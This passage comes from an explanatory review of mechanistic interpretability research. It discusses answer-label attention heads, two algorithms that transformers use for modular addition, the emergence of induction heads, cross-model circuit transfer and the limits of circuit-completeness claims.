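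Some of these were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues found that just three dimensions of the vectors a head compares determine which label it attends to. They guessed that these dimensions represent an item's position in a list, such as "second item", and changed the questions to test this.

Changing the punctuation between the answers made no difference, which is consistent with the guess. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions accounted for only a third to a half of the usual improvement in loss. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, and the model did badly. The heads therefore combine a fairly general representation of position with something specific to the letters A to D. The researchers had found the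 right components, but their description of what those components represent was only partly correct.

### Two algorithms for adding numbers on a clock

Even networks of nearly the same size can solve a task in different ways. The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how small transformers do this. The network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. In the clock example, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum, 420°, is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

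To add angles, the network has to multiply coordinates, as in the identity

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b.$$

It does this on several circles at once, each with a different step between neighbouring numbers. The researchers confirmed the algorithm by removing parts of the representation and checking the effect.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes another algorithm, which small changes to the network's design can produce. If attention gives both numbers a fixed, equal weight, the network receives the midpoint between their two positions on the circle. For 9 and 5, the midpoint lies in the direction of 210°, halfway from the centre to the edge. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it lies at 30°, on the edge. The midpoint of every pair with this sum lies on the same line through the centre, so the network can read the answer from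 the line. A single circle isn't enough for a pair such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every such line. The network needs other circles to tell such pairs apart.

Both algorithms give the right answers, so high accuracy cannot show which one a network uses. Other design choices also affect the solution a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which one-layer networks without attention used about 56 circles for addition with 113 numbers, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. The paper proposes that all these solutions are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. If so, whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how abstractly we describe them.

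### What a small model can establish

A complete account of a small network proves that a mechanism is possible, and theory can help explain how it arises. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training a simplified transformer changes its weights in at most 19 independent directions. Three of these accounted for the emergence of an induction head in their experiments, and the time it took to emerge grew with the square of the context length. Cook and colleagues' small network likewise shows that training can produce routes that at least partly meet their criteria, but not that a language model will develop such routes from ordinary text.

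Researchers can also use a small model to form a hypothesis about a larger one, as Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) did in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*. They scored the importance of 528 components in a one-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, then trained a matrix to convert these into scores for the 700 components of a three-billion-parameter model. To test a predicted circuit, they kept only the highest-scoring components and measured how much of the larger model's normal behaviour remained, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

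On tasks not used to train the matrix, the predicted circuits scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model and 0.25 for random ones. Scrambling the small model's scores lowered the average to about 0.30, so the prediction uses information from the small model. It also uses information from the larger model, because Shao and colleagues trained the matrix on that model's behaviour in the other tasks. Predictions were worse when the models differed more in size, and much worse for Qwen2.5.

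Methods may carry over even when findings don't. Activation patching worked in Chinchilla, which is about 600 times the size of the GPT-2 model in which researchers first described the circuit for the name task. A method's settings may still need adjusting. Xu chose a cut-off for induction heads on a model with 410 million parameters. In Pythia 1B, that cut-off picked out three heads, but Xu had to remove 11 to reduce accuracy to zero.

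### What it leaves open

Studying a small model can't show how common a mechanism is; that requires a study of many models. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 has a second kind of induction head, which finds the earlier copy of the current token and then moves one position forward. Their own models, which handle positions differently, could not use this method. Heads in two models can therefore behave alike on repeated text but work differently inside.

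It also cannot show that a mechanism is the main one in a larger model, where others may compete with it. Induction heads copy tokens from the prompt, so they cannot by themselves supply an answer that the prompt does not contain. For example, if the prompt pairs countries with their capitals and then asks about a new country, the model has to apply the relation rather than copy an answer. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) makes this general point. This limitation may help explain why induction heads mattered so little in Yin and Steinhardt's larger models.

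Completeness is the hardest to establish, even within one model. Tigges and colleagues accepted a circuit once it reproduced 80% of the model's performance, and note that there is no definitive way to check that nothing is missing. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that averaging over many examples can also merge separate mechanisms into one apparent circuit. It cites a study that found three interacting mechanisms by which models track which property belongs to which object, where earlier work had described one.

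The same mistake is possible with expert paths. Athmaram and colleagues built a path for each concept from the most common top expert in each layer. Suppose 40% of a concept's tokens go from expert 1 in the first layer to expert 6 in the second, 30% go from expert 2 to expert 5, and 30% go from expert 3 to expert 5. The path built this way would go from expert 1 to expert 5, though none of the tokens take it.
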